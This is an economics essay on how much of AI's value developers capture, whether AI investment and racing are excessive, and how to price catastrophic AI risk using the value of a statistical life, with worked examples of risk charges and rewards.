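Users can easily switch between AI products. The average respondent in the March 2026 survey used 2.6 of them, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no systematic difference in value between users of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. The $124.50 is what people want for giving up all the tools at once. Someone who would want that much might want almost nothing to give up just one, and no company can charge her for more than the difference between its product and the next best.

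According to Graylin, the price of AI of a given quality is falling more than tenfold each year. The pressure comes partly from open-weight models, which anyone with the hardware can download and run. In his comparison, DeepSeek charged $0.87 for a million tokens (short pieces of text) of output from V4 Pro, a Chinese open-weight model released in April 2026, while OpenAI charged $30 for the same amount from GPT-5.5. At the end of May, six of the ten most used models on OpenRouter, a service that connects customers to many companies' models, were Chinese and open-weight. Graylin also cites a performance gap of only 2.7 percent between the best American and Chinese models. If a free version of a capability arrives a few months after the paid one, the leading developer can charge for it only during those months.

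Buyers have nonetheless been paying the premium. Anthropic charged about 28 times DeepSeek's price for Opus 4.8, and its revenue rose from $4.6 billion in all of 2025 to nearly four times that in a single quarter. Graylin attributes this to novelty and a rush to try AI agents, which he expects to pass. Anthropic's quarterly growth slowed from 144 percent in the second quarter to 47 percent in the third, but growth that fast is not yet evidence that he is right.

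AI developers could capture a large share of the value of their systems now and still capture only a small share in the long run. In Nordhaus's calculation, an innovator's lead halves every three and a half years. If an AI developer's lead halved every six months instead, with the same growth and discount rates, the developer would have to keep 38 percent of the gain at the start to end up with the same 1.8 percent over the innovation's whole life. The shares in the table are for a single year near the start, so a developer could be taking 39 percent of the value of today's systems and still finish with about 2 percent, provided that people go on using the same capabilities after they become nearly free.

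Market power would raise the share of AI's value that developers capture. A company that can tell its customers apart can charge heavy users more. The median regular user values AI at $36.90 a month more than the median infrequent user, and charging by the token already collects more from regular users than a flat subscription does. Free users can also bring in money. Only about 8.5 percent of ChatGPT's weekly users pay, according to PYMNTS, and OpenAI began showing advertisements to others in 2026. Businesses that have built their work around one company's model may find it costly to leave. PitchBook estimated that Anthropic's existing business customers increase their spending by at least 40 percent a year.

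A decisive lead would raise developers' share of AI's value further. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a reading of the prospectus Anthropic published before selling shares to the public, interprets the core of the company's plan as "closing the loop", or using AI to build better AI. If that let one company improve faster than others could copy it, its lead would stop fading and it could keep a large share for years. Graylin doubts that such a lead can last. In 2025 the most popular model on Cursor, a coding tool, changed almost monthly, and even the American monopoly on nuclear weapons lasted only four years. Neither example involves a technology that speeds up its own development, so both are weaker evidence against a plan that depends on AI doing so.

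Investors seem to be betting on high capture, enormous value, or both. In November 2026 OpenAI was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion and Anthropic was aiming for $1.4 trillion, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion*. If the combined $2.65 trillion reflects expected profits, and the owners keep 2.2 percent of the value the companies create, total benefits would be about $120 trillion. Spread out as in Nordhaus's calculation, that is about $8.4 trillion in the first year, or about 8 percent of world output, from two companies. If the owners keep 20 percent, the first-year benefits are under $1 trillion.

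### Whether AI is short of money

A low captured share normally suggests too little investment, but investors are spending heavily on AI. Graylin puts American capital spending on it at over $800 billion for 2026. According to *Economic impact of AI*, a collection of analyses by the research group Epoch AI, the boom has doubled computing infrastructure's share of American GDP. Estimates of Anthropic's spending commitments, based on its prospectus, differ widely. Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, gives a total of $441 billion, while Mowshowitz gives roughly $800 billion for computing alone. If AI chips last about three years, $800 billion of equipment costs some $270 billion a year, more than twice the combined annual sales of OpenAI and Anthropic. However, other companies use the equipment too, and much of it is for demand that investors expect later.

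The size of the spending alone cannot show whether it is too much or too little. Investors who overestimate the share of AI's value that developers capture will invest more than they otherwise would, and in effect their shareholders subsidize the public. Some investors have begun to worry about this. Khaleej Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing shows explosive growth, risks and staggering costs* (2026) described a worldwide fall in AI shares in October as investors doubted that data centers would pay off quickly.

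The race to be first can also draw in too much money. Suppose five laboratories compete to release the next model, and the winner will earn $50 billion. If each has an equal chance, each will spend up to $10 billion, so together they may spend the whole $50 billion. Suppose also that $40 billion of the prize is business taken from the four losers and only $10 billion is payment for something new. If the winner captures 5 percent of the new value, the model is worth $200 billion to society, four times the $50 billion spent. If it captures 40 percent, the model is worth $25 billion, half the amount spent.

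In general, such a race wastes money when the new part of the prize, as a share of the whole prize, is smaller than the share of value that developers capture. Lucking and colleagues' data on listed companies put the new part at about 26 percent of the prize and the captured share at 6 percent, which is why research looked so underfunded there. Nobody has measured the new part for AI. If it were also 26 percent, a dollar spent racing would create about $3.40 of value at a captured share of 8 percent, and about 66 cents at 39 percent. Racing would therefore waste money under some of the table's estimates but not others.

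### The R&D wedge in GATE

Epoch AI has tried to represent ignored spillovers in *GATE* (2025), a model of the whole economy. It links spending on chips and research to the share of human tasks that AI can do, and links that share to economic output, part of which goes back into AI. In the default version, a single imaginary planner makes every investment decision for the benefit of everyone, so all spillovers are counted. Real companies would invest less, and an optional setting called the R&D wedge, ξ, is meant to reproduce this by making the planner count only 1/ξ of each dollar of research spending. Epoch AI sets ξ to 8 by default, with a range of 2 to 20. The planner never learns that research returned more than expected.

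A wedge of 8 sounds like a captured share of one-eighth, or 12.5 percent, but it has a much weaker effect. In GATE the efficiency of chips grows at the rate

g = θ × H^(−φ) × I^λ

where I is research spending, H is the efficiency already reached, and θ and φ are constants. The exponent λ is 0.14, so extra spending has steeply diminishing returns. Replacing I with I/8 multiplies the growth that the planner expects by 8^(−0.14), which is 0.75. The planner thus undervalues an extra dollar of research by only a quarter. (The paper's printed formula for the marginal return omits a factor of 1/ξ that this substitution produces.) To make the planner see one-eighth of the return, ξ would have to be nearly 3 million.

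That helps to explain a result that surprised Epoch AI's researchers. Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, report that the model's ideal investment in AI for 2025 was $25 trillion, roughly a quarter of world output, and that including the wedge hardly changed it. Another reason is that the wedge applies only to research, and much of the money goes to chips. Allowing for uncertainty about how many tasks AI will ever be able to do lowered the figure to about 15 percent of world output, still far more than anyone was spending.

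Potlogea and Ho take the gap as some evidence that the world invests too little in AI, but they warn that the model is meant for qualitative insight and probably omits things investors can see. The gap is weak evidence about spillovers, because users of the model assume the wedge rather than estimate it, and the model's planner has no competitors and so cannot waste money on a race. Potlogea and Ho add that any case for more investment has to be weighed against the negative externalities of AI development, which the $25 trillion excludes.

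## Putting a price on the risk developers do not bear

Pricing the catastrophic-risk externality, p(L − D), requires estimates of three terms. When the loss, L, consists of deaths, governments have a standard way to price it, which they use for roads and air pollution. The part of the loss that the developer bears, D, takes only simple arithmetic to calculate. People disagree most about the probability, p, with estimates ranging from less than 0.01 percent to 99.9 percent.

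### What people pay to avoid a small risk of death

The value of a statistical life is the amount people will pay for a small cut in their risk of death, divided by the size of the cut. In *Mortality Risk Valuation*, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) gives the example of 100,000 people who would each pay $100, on average, to lower their chance of dying in the coming year by 1 in 100,000. Together they would pay $10 million for one fewer expected death, so the value of a statistical life in that group is $10 million. This figure doesn't measure what any of them would accept in exchange for dying, or what they would pay to save a particular person.

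Economists infer the value of a statistical life from what people say they would pay to reduce risk and from what they do, such as demanding extra pay for dangerous jobs or buying smoke detectors. The EPA's default figure, $7.4 million in 2006 dollars, rests on 26 studies, 21 of pay in risky jobs and five of what people said they would pay. The Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021, since updated) gives $14.2 million for 2025, up from $9.1 million for 2012, because prices and real incomes have risen.

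Stanford economist Charles Jones (not the Jones of Jones and Summers) applies the same arithmetic to AI in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* (2025). At $10 million a life, avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 a person, more than American GDP per person of about $85,000. That sum protects the rest of a life, perhaps forty years or more, so people need not pay it all at once. Jones estimates that if the danger is ten or twenty years away, they might pay 5 to 10 percent of their income each year until then, provided the money removes the risk.

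He leaves out the value of future generations, and including it would raise the price. Shulman and Thornley likewise argue in *Longtermism's Limited Role* that ordinary cost-benefit analysis is enough to justify much more government spending on preventing catastrophes.

### The Covid-19 comparison

Jones also compares AI with Covid-19, which killed about 0.3 percent of the people it threatened. The United States lost nearly 4 percent of GDP in 2020 as people stopped traveling, shopping and going to work. Many experts think the risk from AI over the next decade or two is at least 0.3 percent, so Jones argues that a similar sacrifice might be worthwhile.

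Four percent of GDP is about $3,400 a person. If spending that much had removed the whole 0.3 percent risk, Americans would have paid about $1.1 million for each death avoided, roughly a ninth of the usual figure. Jones concedes there is little reason to think 4 percent was the right amount. In earlier work with Robert Hall and Peter Klenow, he calculated that society would have paid 28 percent of GDP to avoid a pandemic that killed 0.44 percent of the population.

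Danial Lashkari's *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI’s Existential Risk?”* points out that Covid-19 caused identifiable deaths and the cost of limiting it was well defined, while the danger from AI is more speculative and it is less clear what spending to reduce it would achieve. He suggests climate change as another comparison. Its trends are easier to predict, and the United States spends about 0.6 to 1.2 percent of GDP on limiting it.

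The incentives differ too. Someone who stayed home in April 2020 cut her own chance of dying, so she had a private reason to pay her share of the 4 percent. She can't lower her own risk from a runaway AI system that way, so the money would have to come from governments or developers, and the pandemic is weak evidence that either would pay.

### How much to spend on lowering the risk

A price on the risk does not settle how much to spend against it, because spending may not work. Jones's model has one decision. People have income y, spend x of it on making AI safer, and consume the rest. They choose x to maximize

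u(y − x) + (1 − δ(x)) × βV

Here u is the satisfaction they get from consumption now, δ(x) is the risk of extinction after they have spent x, V is the value of the rest of their lives if they survive, and β discounts V because it comes later. At the best x, another dollar of consumption is worth as much as the extra chance of survival that dollar could buy.

Jones assumes that money can remove only part of the risk and that each dollar does less than the one before. Let z be total spending, measured in years of GDP. The remaining risk is then

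δ = δ0 × [(1 − φ) + φ(1 − ξ)^z]

where δ0 is the risk with no spending, φ the fraction of it that money could ever remove, and ξ the part of that fraction that one full year's GDP removes. In his baseline δ0 is 1 percent and φ and ξ are both one-half. Spending a whole year's GDP would therefore cut the risk from 1 percent to 0.75 percent.

With these numbers and ten years until the danger arrives, Jones finds that the best policy is to spend 15.8 percent of GDP every year, which leaves a risk of 0.67 percent. He then changes one input at a time:

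| Input | Baseline | Range in the simulations | Best share of GDP at a lower value | Best share of GDP at a higher value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk with no spending | 1% | 0 to 2% | 8.3% (at 0.5%) | 23.2% (at 2%) |
| Fraction that money can remove | 50% | 0 to 100% | 5.9% (at 20%) | 20.8% (at 80%) |
| Part of that fraction removed by a year's GDP | 50% | 0 to 99% | 7.2% (at 20%) | 12.5% (at 80%) |
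| Value of a life | $10 million | $5 million to $15 million | 8.3% (at $5 million) | 20.2% (at $15 million) |
| Years until the danger arrives | 10 | 5 to 20 | 16.9% (at 5) | 10.2% (at 20) |

Since nobody knows the right inputs, Jones also ran a Monte Carlo simulation, repeating the calculation with 10 million randomly drawn sets of inputs. Every value in each input's range was equally likely. The optimal spending averaged 8.1 percent of GDP. It was at least 1 percent in 65.1 percent of the runs and exactly zero in 33.1 percent. When he raised the maximum risk to 10 percent, the average rose to 20.7 percent and the share of runs where it was zero fell to 12.8 percent.

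In the runs with no spending, either the risk is very small or money does little to reduce it. The externality is small in the first case but can be large in the second. If the risk is 2 percent and no amount of research can lower it, the best safety budget is zero, but the public still bears the risk, and the only way left to reduce it is to build less AI. Lashkari doubts that anyone can fully separate the choice of how much to spend on safety from the choice of how much AI to build, because most proposals for making AI safer would also change how much of it companies build.

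### Ten years of spending and one year of cost

The spending in Jones's baseline is too high for the value he puts on a life. Each American would give up 15.8 percent of about $85,000 a year for ten years, or about $134,000, to reduce the risk of death by a third of a percentage point. At $10 million a life, that reduction is worth about $33,000. Jones calculates that people would pay at most 60 percent of one year's GDP to remove all of the removable risk, but in his baseline they spend 158 percent to remove two-thirds of it.

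The cause seems to be a mismatch of units. Jones's equation counts one year of lower consumption but ten years of safety spending. Counting all ten years of lower consumption has the same effect on the answer as dividing the risk by ten. With that correction, the 15.8 percent corresponds to a risk of 10 percent, and the 8.3 percent to a risk of 5 percent. At his baseline risk of 1 percent, optimal spending is zero. In a rough recalculation of the simulation, optimal spending is zero in more than three-quarters of the runs, compared with a third in Jones's version. He kept the equation in slides from August 2025, and Gilson (2026), in an article for Stanford's business school, still gave the average as slightly more than 8 percent of GDP.

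A simpler test is to ask how much a given sum must lower the risk to be worth spending. In his slides, Jones called it straightforward to justify $100 billion a year, a third of 1 percent of GDP. At $10 million each, the lives of 340 million Americans are worth $3,400 trillion, so $100 billion is well spent if it lowers the risk of losing them all by 0.003 percentage points, say from 1 percent to 0.997 percent. With Jones's baseline inputs, it would lower the risk by only about 0.001 points and so would not be worth it. But under those inputs, $31 trillion of safety spending would remove just a quarter of the risk. The first $100 billion would presumably go to the cheapest and most useful precautions, so it might lower the risk by more, though nobody has measured by how much.

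### The risk that one year of chatbots would pay for

The price of the risk does not depend on Jones's equation. At $100,000 per person, a 1 percent risk of death for 340 million Americans costs $34 trillion. American users get about $183 billion a year in consumer surplus from generative AI, so the risk costs as much as 186 years of that surplus.

The break-even risk is the one at which the two sides are equal:

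$183 billion / (340 million × $10 million) = 0.0054 percent

The average American's share of the surplus is $538 a year, which at EPA rates compensates for a 0.0054 percent chance of dying, or about 1 in 18,600. With the Department of Transportation's $14.2 million value of a statistical life, the break-even risk falls to 0.0038 percent.

The invented example in the opening section put L at $200 trillion, the value of 20 million lives. If the catastrophe killed every American, L would be $3,400 trillion. At the example's one-in-a-thousand chance, the expected loss would be $3.4 trillion, more than three times the $1 trillion benefit. Counting the rest of the world would raise the loss further, but it would also add foreign users' surplus to the benefit.

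The break-even is only a rough guide, partly because the $183 billion is the value of the chatbots people already use, while most people who worry about extinction worry about systems that nobody has built yet. Those systems might be worth far more. If they were worth $3 trillion a year to Americans, about a tenth of GDP, one year of that value would match a risk of 0.09 percent. The surplus also comes every year, so ten years of it at the present rate would match a one-time extinction risk of 0.054 percent. But if today's chatbots would remain available without further development, their surplus is not a reason to risk building the next generation.

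The method also works better for small risks than for large ones. EPA regulations typically change a person's chance of death by up to 1 in 1,000 a year, and a 1 percent risk is ten times that. At the same rate, each person would pay $2.5 million to avoid a 25 percent risk, more than the average American consumes in forty years. People cannot pay more than they have, so the method overstates what they would pay to avoid a large risk. However, it understates what they would accept to bear one, since many people would not agree to certain death for any sum. Developers impose the risk on a public that never agreed to it, so the sum people would accept seems the fairer measure. By that measure, $34 trillion may be too low.

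Lashkari also asks whether extinction is the same as the deaths of all individuals. According to the EPA, people often pay more for a risk reduction that protects others too, so a person's payment for her own safety leaves out some of what she would pay to protect her children.

### Whether developers have enough to lose

Barnett doubted that developers had reason to race, because an existential risk would fall on them too, but they would bear only a small share of the expected loss. If a catastrophe killed all Americans, the staff of an AI company with 5,000 employees would account for 1 in 68,000 of the deaths. At $10 million a life, a 1 percent risk of that catastrophe is an expected loss of $500 million for the staff and $34 trillion for the country. If the company is worth $1.4 trillion, the valuation Anthropic was aiming for in November 2026, its owners also face an expected loss of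 $14 billion. The staff and owners together bear about 0.04 percent of the total expected loss. If the catastrophe killed everyone on Earth, the staff would account for about 1 in 1.6 million of the deaths.

A defender of the developers could answer that headcounts are irrelevant because a few people make the decision. A founder who is already rich gains little from another billion dollars and would lose everything if he died. He would not take a serious risk of death for money, so his continuing to build would show that he thinks the risk is tiny.

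Whether a founder would refuse a given risk of death depends on how quickly extra money loses its value to him. In Jones's model it loses value so quickly that someone who already consumes 1,000 times as much as the average American would not accept a risk above about 0.02 percent for any amount of money. But the studies Lashkari cites find that the value of a statistical life rises only in proportion to income, or more slowly. A founder with 1,000 times the average income would then value his life at between $316 million and $10 billion, and would want between $32 million and $1 billion to accept a 10 percent risk. A 2 percent stake in a company worth $1.4 trillion is worth $28 billion, so on those figures he would take the risk, though studies of ordinary workers' pay are limited evidence about billionaires. Jones wondered in his slides whether entrepreneurs are just not very risk averse.

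People who believe in the risk keep building AI. Jacob Coxon, who resigned in September 2026 after three years at OpenAI and Anthropic, said that the people building the technology sincerely think it could wipe out humanity before the decade ends, according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans and Explain Their Case*. Coxon is one departing employee, but his former colleague Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment, then put the chance of extinction within a decade above 10 percent. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists the estimate of Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as 10 to 25 percent.

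Jones explained this to Gilson as a prisoner's dilemma. Each laboratory reasons that slowing down would not change what happens, and that it may be safer than the others, so it should stay in the race. Suppose the total risk is 10 percent, and a founder thinks it would fall to 9.9 percent if he quit. If he values his life at $1 billion, staying in costs him $1 million, which is trivial beside what he stands to earn, but it costs other Americans $3.4 trillion. If he thinks his company is safer than the one that would replace it, he will even believe that quitting would raise the risk. A founder's fear of death restrains him only to the extent that he thinks his choice changes the outcome, and in a race he may think it changes very little.

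### Estimates of the probability

AI Impacts, a research group, has surveyed published AI researchers about the risk since 2016. Its 2023 survey asked how likely AI progress was to lead to human extinction or an equally lasting and severe disempowerment of humanity. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) gives a median of 5 percent and a mean of 16.2 percent, from 1,321 answers.

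AI Impacts ran the next round in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), the median doubled to 10 percent, while the mean rose only to 18.3 percent. Across three versions of the question combined, 51 percent of researchers gave a probability of at least 10 percent and 26 percent gave at least 25 percent. Hanania, in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, reports that a quarter of the researchers gave 1 percent or less, and he concludes that the field can't agree on anything.

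The survey has several weaknesses. AI Impacts invited researchers at 19,874 addresses, and about 10 percent responded. Those who did may worry more than those who did not, though AI Impacts also thinks it reached too few people at the leading companies, which now publish less. Lashkari lists biases that affect such answers, including overconfidence and how a question is framed. He also quotes Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, who complained that many of the questions take the "AI-doomer" perspective.

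The question also covers permanent disempowerment, which need not kill anyone. The value of a statistical life prices only deaths, so it cannot price this harm. Lashkari's examples of existential catastrophes without deaths include a concentration of economic and political power. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, experts see about a 25 percent chance that two more of the world's eight largest democracies will become authoritarian by 2040 if AI progress is rapid.

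Individual estimates are further apart. *The AI Risk Spectrum* lists Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI, at less than 0.01 percent, Geoffrey Hinton at 10 to 20 percent, and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy at 99.9 percent. Hinton told the BBC in September 2026 that 10 percent within a decade was not an unreasonable estimate, but that nobody knows how to estimate the risk. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) gives estimates from two insiders, both higher than Hubinger's. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the risk of extinction at about 50 percent without giving a date. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put it at 70 percent within three years without regulation or a coordinated slowdown.

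These risk estimates are hard to average because they cover different periods and events and make different assumptions about what governments will do. A Bloomberg article reprinted in Greek by Insider.gr describes the Forecasting Research Institute's surveys as the best attempt so far, because the institute asks experts and experienced forecasters for specific predictions and then checks their accuracy. However, no forecaster has a record of predicting extinctions. The article concludes that AI will probably not kill everyone but that the odds are still worryingly high.

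Smaller catastrophes may be more likely, but they are no easier to price. NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* reports that more than 270 experts assembled by the MIT AI Risk Initiative saw a 10 percent chance that, without more safeguards, AI would cause a catastrophe within five years with more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial losses. A million deaths valued at $10 million each come to $10 trillion, so a 10 percent chance of that loss has an expected cost of $1 trillion. A 10 percent chance of losing $100 billion has an expected cost of $10 billion. The forecast is consistent with either figure because the experts gave one probability covering both outcomes.

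### How the price moves with the estimate

The expected loss is proportional to p, so all of this disagreement passes straight into the price. The table values American lives at $10 million each and treats every estimate as a probability of death:

| Estimate | Probability | Cost per American | Cost to all Americans | Years of the $183 billion surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeCun's upper limit | 0.01% | $1,000 | $340 billion | 1.9 |
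| Lower quartile of researchers, 2024; Jones's baseline | 1% | $100,000 | $34 trillion | 186 |
| Median researcher, 2023 | 5% | $500,000 | $170 trillion | 929 |
| Median researcher, 2024 | 10% | $1 million | $340 trillion | 1,858 |
| Mean of researchers, 2024 | 18.3% | $1.83 million | $622 trillion | 3,400 |
| Upper quartile of researchers, 2024 | 25% | $2.5 million | $850 trillion | 4,645 |

The dollar figures in the lower rows are far more than anyone could pay, and they show little except that the loss would be enormous. The top row is more informative. Even at the upper limit given by LeCun, who is among the least worried people in the field, the risk would cost more than one year's surplus from today's chatbots. Over a decade, the benefits of AI can easily exceed a risk of that size. To exceed a 1 percent risk, the benefits would have to come mostly from systems that do not exist yet.

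Someone who does not know whom to believe should average the probabilities, weighted by how much she trusts each source. Suppose she gives LeCun a 90 percent chance of being right and the median researcher a 10 percent chance. Her own estimate is 0.9 × 0.01 percent plus 0.1 × 10 percent, which is about 1 percent, or a hundred times LeCun's. The small chance that the pessimists are right therefore accounts for nearly all of the price. Treating the risk as negligible requires being almost certain that the pessimists are wrong. Lashkari raises the more cautious alternative of planning for the worst plausible probability when nobody can say which is correct.

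A low estimate may also depend on the policy it is supposed to inform. A reader of Hanania's article noted that some optimists surely expect governments to ban or restrict dangerous systems. If a forecaster gives 1 percent because she expects strict regulation, but would give 8 percent without it, the price of leaving developers alone is $272 trillion, not $34 trillion. Williams and the MIT experts explicitly assume no new safeguards. The AI Impacts question sets no such condition, so its median reflects both the danger of the technology and each researcher's guess about the response to it.

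## When a benefit to others can be subtracted from a risk to others

Once both external effects have a price, subtracting the smaller from the larger is sometimes the right way to decide policy, depending on how many decisions the developer is making.

### When one payment is enough

Suppose a beekeeper's hives pollinate a neighbor's orchard and her bees sting his pickers. Each hive adds $60 a year to the apple crop and costs $20 in lost work. Nobody pays her for the apples or charges her for the stings, so she keeps too few hives. The town can fix this by paying her the difference, $40 a hive. Paying her $60 and billing her $20 would have the same effect but take more paperwork.

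Suppose a beekeeper's bees pollinate a nearby apple orchard but also sting people. A regulator can subtract the harm of the stings from the value of the extra apples and pay her the difference, because she decides only how many hives to keep and each hive brings apples and stings in fixed proportion. If the tenth hive brought as many stings as the first but few extra apples, because the orchard already had plenty of bees, the right payment would shrink with each hive and might become a tax. Similarly, if the most capable AI systems carry most of the danger, a regulator could still subtract the risk from the benefit, but would have to do so separately for each size of system.

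Now suppose she can buy a gentler strain of bee for an extra $6 a hive, which cuts the cost of the stings from $20 to $4. The town as a whole would gain $10 a hive. But the town pays her $40 whichever bees she keeps, so she has no reason to switch. If the town instead pays her $60 for the apples and charges her for the stings that actually happen, she gets $40 with the old bees and $56 with the gentle ones. The extra $16 more than covers the $6, so she switches. The town can still write her a single check, as long as the amount depends on the actual cost of the stings.

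The general principle, which economists call Tinbergen's rule, is that a government with several independent targets needs at least as many independent instruments. The town has two targets, the number of hives and the temper of the bees, and a flat $40 can hit only one of them. For an AI developer, the two targets are scale (how much AI to build and how fast) and care.

Faivre and Cen reach a similar view of AI taxes. They survey taxes on company profits, AI services and specific AI activities, and conclude that each tax has to fit the harm it is meant to address. For instance, a tax on chatbot subscriptions would reduce the number of subscribers but give the company no new reason to test its next model.

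### A developer that can choose how careful to be

The hypothetical developer in the opening section skipped a precaution worth twenty times its cost. A second hypothetical example shows which policies would change a decision like that. Figures are in billions of dollars unless noted. The system costs 30 to develop and is worth 1,000 to everyone combined, including the 50 that the developer captures. A catastrophe would cost 50,000 (5 million lives at $10 million each), of which the developer would bear 100. The risk of catastrophe is 1 percent without special precautions and 0.2 percent if the developer spends 15 on safety.

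| | Without safety spending | With safety spending |
|---|---|---|
| Captured benefit | 50 | 50 |
| Development cost | −30 | −30 |
| Safety spending | 0 | −15 |
| Developer's own expected loss | −1 | −0.2 |
| **Developer's payoff** | **19** | **4.8** |
| Uncaptured benefit | 950 | 950 |
| Expected loss to others | −499 | −99.8 |
| **Society's payoff** | **470** | **855** |

The developer skips the precautions, because they would cost it 15 and save it 0.8. They would save society 400.

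Subtracting one externality from the other shows that the unsafe project does other people 451 more good than harm. But this doesn't justify leaving the developer alone, because society would then get 470 instead of 855, a loss of 385. The public gets the uncaptured benefit whether the project is safe or unsafe, just as it does with or without the railroad's chimney screen.

The government could try several corrections:

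| Policy | Developer's payoff without safety | Developer's payoff with safety | What the developer does | Society gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 19 | 4.8 | Builds without safety | 470 |
| Fixed subsidy equal to the net externality (451) | 470 | 455.8 | Builds without safety | 470 |
| Charge for the full external risk | −480 | −95 | Does not build | 0 |
| Reward for the full uncaptured benefit (950) | 969 | 954.8 | Builds without safety | 470 |
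| Charge and reward together | 470 | 855 | Builds with safety | 855 |

The full risk charge has the worst result. The developer pays for all of the expected loss but keeps only 5 percent of the benefit, so it abandons a project worth 855. People who want to weigh AI's spillovers against its risks are right that correcting one distortion can make matters worse if another, in the opposite direction, stays in place. Economists call this a problem of the second best.

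With both the charge and the reward, the developer's payoffs match society's exactly, so it chooses what society would choose. The safe project loses the developer 95 under the full charge, so any reward above 95 is enough to get it built, far less than 950. The developer pays a charge of 99.8 on the safe project, so the government could give back 96 as a flat refund and keep 3.8. The refund must not depend on how risky the project is, or it would cancel the charge's incentive to reduce risk.

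A charge of 20 for each percentage point of risk, about 4 percent of the full rate, would also work here without any reward. The developer would lose 1 without safety spending and make 0.8 with it, so it would build the safe version. A rule requiring the 15 of safety spending would have the same effect. Both work because the safe version is slightly profitable before any charge. If the precautions cost 20, the developer would lose money on the safe version even without a charge. Society would still gain 850 from the project, but no charge or rule could get it built without some reward.

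The small charge also looks better than it should because the example allows only one size of system. A developer that could build a system twice as large would still ignore most of the benefit of doing so, and a charge of 20 a point would still leave out most of the risk.

Now suppose a catastrophe would cost 500,000, ten times as much as before, and the developer would still bear only 100 of it. Society would lose 4,030 if the developer built the system without safety spending and 45 with it, so the system should not be built. The developer would still earn 19 without the spending or 4.8 with it. With the full charge and reward in place, the developer would face society's losses and drop the project. The government would need to know p and L, but it would not have to decide beforehand whether AI was good on balance.

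The precautions also change which projects are worth having. They raise the catastrophe cost at which society breaks even from 97,000, or about 9.7 million lives, to 477,500, or nearly 48 million lives. Whether AI's benefits exceed its risks therefore depends partly on how carefully people build it, so nobody can answer that question first and then use the answer to decide whether care matters.

### When rivals compete for speed

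The developer in the example has no competitors. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), several firms race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. Each firm divides limited resources between speed, which raises its chance of building AGI first, and safety, which lowers the chance that AGI is disastrous but delays its arrival.

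In this model, splitting the same total resources among more firms makes the race faster and more dangerous, because each firm puts a larger share into speed. Firms expect to gain from AGI below a critical market size, but above it they expect to lose and race anyway. In an article by the Harris School of Public Policy (2026), where two of the three economists work, Dziuda explains that a disaster would hurt a firm whether or not it had taken part, so it may as well try to win.

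Extra resources always bring AGI sooner, but their effect on safety depends on the size of the market. Below a critical size, a firm with more resources builds a safer AGI, and above it a more dangerous one. A single tax on computing power, meant to control the risk, would leave every firm with fewer resources, and in a market of a few firms this could make each of them less careful. Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that a cautious public project or a firm's binding commitment to go slowly can help in some circumstances.

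*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three laboratories that choose how much of their computing power to spend on making AI more capable during a "takeoff", the period in which AI goes from automating programming to outdoing human scientists in every field. A catastrophe at any one of them destroys what all three stand to gain. With illustrative numbers, the laboratories finish the takeoff in 18 months with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe if they race, and in 69 months with a 4.1 percent chance under a common limit on research.

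Gan then tests care on its own by making all the laboratories spend 25 percent of their computing power on safety, up from the normal 5 percent, without limiting their speed. This lowers the chance of catastrophe only to 53.6 percent. Part of the reason is that Gan assumes diminishing returns, so five times the computing power produces only about 1.6 times as much safety knowledge. Time matters too, because about half of the safety learning in the model happens without dedicated computing power.

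The 75 percent figure comes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan treats it as the top of a range. Gan also set the strength of competition so that the laboratories would choose the speed the scenario assumes. The numbers therefore illustrate how the parts of the model interact but are not evidence about how dangerous AI is.

Gan separates two reasons why laboratories race. Each bears only part of the risk it creates, and each wants the prize for being first. Gan's figures imply that making every laboratory bear all the risk it adds to the industry would close about 60 percent of the gap between the chance of catastrophe under racing and the chance under coordination. That assumes a 75 percent chance of catastrophe at full speed, and the share rises to about 80 percent if that chance is 25 percent. Competition for the prize accounts for the rest. Much of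 that competition is business stealing, so it is a third gap between private and social interests, and subtracting risks from spillovers leaves it out.

Gan applies the model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed in September 2026. The accord calls for safety controls and audits but sets no limit on speed. In the model, the accord could make the laboratories more careful but would not slow the race, since each would gain as much as before from speeding up.

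*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) gives another reason to doubt that progress on safety will slow a race. In its model, two firms compete while safety knowledge advances at a fixed pace that neither controls. Once the leading AI system gets ahead of safety, there is some risk of a disaster that ends both firms' profits. Even if safety advances almost as fast as AI can, both firms may race. Slowing down becomes easier to sustain if the firms bear any of the loss to society, and a risk charge would make them bear some of it.

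### Safety research also spills over

The spillovers discussed so far are all good reasons to build more AI, but safety research has spillovers too. Andrew Leigh, an economist and Australian minister, makes this point in the Australian Treasury's *The economics of human extinction* (2026). In his framework, the risk of extinction rises with the stock of dangerous capability and falls with the stock of defenses. Whoever spends on capability profits from it, while much of the gain from spending on defenses goes to rivals and future generations. Leigh concludes that the problem with AI is the mix of innovation rather than the amount.

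*Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2025), a paper from the University of Oxford, describes a public good as something open to everyone that one person can use without leaving less for others. A published method for stopping a model from helping with bioweapons fits this description, but a company's own guards and locked server rooms don't, so only some safety spending produces spillovers.

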